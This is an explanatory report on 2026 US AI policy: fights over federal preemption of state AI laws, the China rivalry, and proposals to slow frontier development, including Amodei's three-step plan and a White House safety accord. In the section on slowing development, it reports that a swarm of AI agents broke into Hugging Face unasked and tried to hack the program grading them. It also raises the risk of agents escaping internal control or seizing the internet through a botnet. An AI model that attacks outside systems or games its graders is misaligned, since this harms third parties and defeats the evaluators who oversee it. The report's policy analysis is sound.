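- In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act must give way where they conflict with federal regulation.
- The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public.

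The campaign against state laws had its clearest success in Colorado, though the state may have had other reasons to retreat. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a request to veto it from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan tried for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the companies and people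 who use AI.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this. Under what she calls "floor preemption", a state law remains in force if it is more protective than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers a hypothetical 15 days to report a serious incident, a new state law could still require a report within three days, which the July bill would have blocked. A state law that allowed 30 days would be preempted. Developers would then have to meet the strictest state's deadline, so industry would get little of the uniformity it wanted.

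*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. On 22 November, governors from both parties asked Congress to deal with national and international risks itself and leave states the authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

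By then, the industry was relying more on other arguments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which CCIA's Matt Schruers talked about conflicting definitions and the cost to small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association's model assumes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year ban, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

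At the start of December 2026, after a year and a half of attempts to pass one, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The rivalry with China kept the proposal on the agenda and gave the president a justification for acting alone, but it didn't produce a majority in Congress. A model that includes only the United States and China leaves out state governments, which turned out to be the main obstacle.

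### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also paid for election campaigns. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee wants one national standard for AI and promised to oppose policies that would help China overtake America.

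In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards on AI and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. The group also campaigns for export controls on chips to keep America ahead of its authoritarian rivals. Both sides of the debate over AI regulation thus used the China argument, and a voter who cared only about beating China would have learned little from either about which candidate to choose.

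### What the government can ask in return

When companies tell the government they are vital to national security, they give it a reason to scrutinize their conduct. AI Now writes that the Trump administration probably expects the industry to align itself more closely with the state, and has deliberately left unclear what that means. Some companies had already moved in that direction. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its models for national security work that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

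Anthropic's letter is an example of how such an argument can be used against the company that makes it. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and to restrict exports of certain model weights. Fifteen months later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had asked for a narrower limit, on exporting weights rather than using models, but it had helped make the case that frontier models belong under export control.

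Companies that disagree with the administration also have to defend their loyalty. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Amodei replied with a public statement about his company's commitment to American leadership in AI. He supported the administration on energy and wanted stricter controls on China than it did, but that didn't protect Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms four months later. Since everyone in the argument claims to want America to win, an official can present almost any dissent as help for China.

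The China argument also reduces American AI companies' foreign sales. OpenAI proposed barring China and its closest partners from American AI systems. In September 2025, Anthropic went further than the law required and stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. It estimates the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

The damage in friendly countries is harder to measure. Google wanted governments to accept the results of tests by a company's home government, so that a model approved in Washington could be sold in London or Paris without further checks. That requires foreigners to trust Washington with their interests, and the ban on Fable 5 gave them a reason not to. Meta's open models avoid part of the problem, because nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. According to Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*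 (2026), Mark Zuckerberg was still promoting them in August 2026 as part of a battle against Chinese competitors.

### Researchers born in China

Talk of a contest with China makes many people at American laboratories uncomfortable. In 2022, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. First degrees are only a rough guide to where people were born, but the two countries are clearly competing, to a large extent, for the same people.

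So far most Chinese researchers at American institutions have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still were. This counts against the claim that hostility has already driven them out. But the researchers in that group were established before most of the events in question. Many had probably obtained permanent residence and started families, which makes people less likely to move. The figure is a much poorer guide to where students in Beijing will now choose to do a doctorate.

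Such a student faces more obstacles than the 2019 group did. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee also applies to Indians and Europeans, so rivalry with China can't be the main reason. It also makes it harder to stay ahead of China. Google had asked the government to use its immigration powers to help companies recruit and keep AI experts.

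Some of the companies' other requests could divide their own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted faster security clearances, and Anthropic also wanted classified channels between AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies. Clearances normally require American citizenship. As more of a laboratory's important work requires a clearance, employees who are Chinese citizens can do less of it, however long they have worked there.

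There is no good evidence yet on whether the Fable 5 ban, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, persuaded Chinese-born researchers to return to China, as Gary Marcus predicted it would. Carnegie finished its study before the ban.

At least one researcher has left an AI company partly because of what it said about China. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude, resigned from Anthropic in September 2025 after less than a year. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to the company's statements about China, which it had described as an adversarial nation, and he believed that most of his colleagues disagreed with those statements. He then joined Google DeepMind, an American competitor, rather than a Chinese company.

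## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build frontier AI asked the American government to help them slow down, and President Trump refused. The first appeal came on 28 July from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed with a plan on 12 September. By then, AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training or testing.

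### The employees' letter

The employees wrote in their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026). They asked the government to support an international effort to develop such tools for "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. One such tool might check whether a company or country is secretly training a more powerful model.

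The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for preparation for future coordination, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* attributes this to the view that no company or country can slow AI down alone.

This letter put little pressure on the companies, because the employees who signed it made no threats and some of their bosses signed it too. By contrast, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. The letter did make it harder for officials to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders had.

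### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing frontier development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

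Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time well. He believed that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, companies would continue to train models, but would take long enough to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

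1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished models, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

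The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company that has promised to train more slowly could cheat, so its competitors would be foolish to rely on its word. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

### Replies from the other companies

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too. Elon Musk's first reply was "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

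Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself probably wouldn't slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model at the time. Holding back a release keeps customers from misusing a model but doesn't stop the model from escaping control inside the company.

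Mark Zuckerberg and other company leaders signed a White House agreement on safety. He then called their promises of internal controls and audits "a significant positive step" in a 30 September post, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He didn't mention the speed of development.

### Trump's objections and the American lead

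Within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His main objection was that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Trump also ruled out "brakes" on AI around the time of his September summit with President Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

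A model that includes only the United States and China would have predicted this refusal, since a government that fears losing has little reason to hold back its own side. But the model cannot explain the request, because it leaves out the American companies that made it.

Trump also claims that America is well ahead, which weakens his objection. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down without an agreement, notes that the need to coordinate with China rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake America. If America has a large lead, it can give up part of that lead and stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model also finds that a larger gap allows the leader to be more careful. Someone who thinks China is only a few months behind has a better case against slowing down alone.

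Amodei also wants to keep the lead. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models against theft, and stop foreign companies from training their models on American models' answers. If these measures worked, China would slow down too, and American companies could take more time without falling behind.

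In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard finds it unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why it would matter more than factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

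Amodei's emphasis on the American lead may have made his plan easier to defend in Washington, though it didn't persuade Trump. In China, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, suggests another problem. In its model of a race, a country that is behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

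### What a company loses by slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes company leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but whose companies could lose too much by slowing down alone.

A company that slowed development would lose customers to any competitor that released a better model. Investors might then put their money elsewhere, while suppliers would still expect to be paid. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models might leave too.

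The company would also lose influence over its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. A company that believes this can justify almost any effort to stay ahead as a contribution to safety.

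But slowing down has some advantages for recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for an extra safety test than for a long delay, since few competitors would copy a practice that made their products visibly worse.

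Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough idea of the cost. Annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If growth continued at that pace and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower than without the delay, or about $1.2 billion less revenue a month. The real cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can also grow by selling more of its existing models. A delay of one or two years would cost far more and give competitors time to take its existing customers.

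### Why the companies can't simply agree

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. But American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, they would spend less on improvements, and customers who wanted a better model would have nowhere to get one. To those customers, the agreement would look much like one between oil producers to pump less oil. Lawfare warns that a coordinated pause would be illegal *per se* if a court considered it a restriction of output. The court would then condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, so the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it had prevented a disaster.

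In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a pausing scheme that starts with testing models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and other developers are told about the failure. They pause work on similar models while the danger is investigated, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

According to Lawfare, the legal risk of such a scheme depends on how firmly it commits the companies. A company that independently decides to stop after learning that a rival's model failed a test is in a fairly strong legal position. A binding promise to stop whenever a rival does is riskier, because each company gives up its freedom to compete. Limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei wants, seem riskier still if they apply even when no model has failed a test.

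Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from milder cooperation, such as testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, including when this would clearly do good. The companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the problem because it gives them a convenient reason not to slow down, even though competition law doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone.

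Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let companies agree on limits. One risk is that companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily move on to discussing prices. A waiver would also not limit a company that refused to take part.

Regulation could solve both problems. Companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves, and reluctant competitors would have to follow it too. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing". Because passing a law takes time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

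### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed an agreement with the industry. The companies promised to check their own models, and the government imposed no new rules. The other signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The White House calls the document its Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company promised:

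1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors.

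The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or method for testing models. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and test, which would make the results hard to compare. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

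Amodei's essays went considerably further:

| | Amodei's proposals | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Permanent evaluators with access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Limits on speed | Yes, by agreement or law | None |
| Government power to stop a model | Yes, before training, internal use or release | None |
| Legal force | Eventually a law for all frontier companies | Voluntary |

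Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, but the accord requires less. An auditor who visits once a year and reads the documents a company provides would satisfy it, yet could easily miss what a permanent evaluator would see.

The accord responds to the attack on Hugging Face, since the companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems. It also covers models during training, which the White House's voluntary pre-release review does not. But its signatories didn't promise to slow development, so Trump could sign it without accepting the argument for a slowdown, and the companies wouldn't fall behind their competitors by signing.

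### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, five days before the accord. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, to continue by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement.

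Such a channel could be useful if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident. Without it, Chinese officials might assume that the American government had ordered the attack. But the Greek technology site InfoCom reported after the summit that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

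Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that Xi stressed that AI must remain "under human control", whereas Trump talked about America's lead. This reverses the usual American picture of a reckless China that would exploit any pause. But Xi's statement is weak evidence of what China would do, because he can call for human control without slowing any Chinese company down.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged cooperation to prevent security risks from AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which gives both accounts, adds that America will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

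The agreement on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company could honour it and still develop new models as fast as before. An agreement on speed would also be much harder to check. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground ones, because nobody could detect those from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

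Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies that admit them. A treaty with China would require each government to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories or trust inspectors it hadn't chosen. This obstacle is a better reason to doubt the third step of Amodei's plan than Trump's remark about winning, and it would remain even under a president who wanted a slowdown.

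### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk, as long as it followed a defined procedure.

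Anthropic would thus accept a stronger version of the power that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 in June. The defined procedure is presumably meant to address Anthropic's complaints about that ban.

Amodei also opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This position goes against Anthropic's own interests in one respect, because a company that must follow a federal law would usually prefer not to follow fifty state laws as well.

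### Sincere concern, protection or bargaining

Many critics think Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from competition. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would create an AI cartel, because only established companies could afford them. It notes that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

It also objects to METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. These ties are a good reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, though they don't show that METR would be lenient with Anthropic.

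A well-known answer to Trump's question about industries that seek their own regulation is the economist George Stigler's argument, made about fifty years ago, that industries often acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. Regulation also need not bankrupt a company if all its competitors must follow the same rules.

This reading explains audits and licences better than a limit on the pace of development. A limit at the frontier most restricts the companies already there and gives those behind them time to catch up. A company that only wanted to keep newcomers out would gain more from audit and licensing requirements. The effect on newcomers also depends on who the rules cover. If they apply only to companies training the largest models, most start-ups will never have to follow them, and a company that can pay for such a model can probably pay for an evaluator.

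The essay can also be read as an attempt to get government help. Anthropic had been asking for stricter chip controls since at least March 2025, well before Amodei wanted to slow down, so the danger he described in September can't be the original reason for that request. In September he also asked for an antitrust waiver and protection against foreign companies that copy American models. Without such protection, a slowdown in America would help Chinese developers, whose models compete with Claude.

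The concern may still be sincere. Employees at several competing companies had expressed a similar worry in July, and proposing to slow growth is a strange way to attract investors two months before a flotation. But some readers saw the essay as marketing for the flotation, because a company seems more valuable if its product might be powerful enough to overwhelm its makers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry regulating itself, whatever Amodei's motives are. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he objects for that reason. After Trump's refusal, the companies decide almost everything. Amodei now also asks for a law and government testing, so he and Karpf disagree less about the aim than about how much the companies should decide before a law exists.

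### Promises and conduct

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of its intentions than its arguments are. Some of its conduct supports Amodei, since the company has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and it delayed its next model. He writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

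In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. In October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it told investors that it planned to have AI do AI research. A month earlier, Amodei had named that kind of research as his first reason for slowing down. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but is unwilling to fall behind while others continue.

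In the November essay, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders can't enforce that promise, because Anthropic's leaders would decide whether the condition had been met. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two, and by the end of November Anthropic had announced a delay of at least six weeks.
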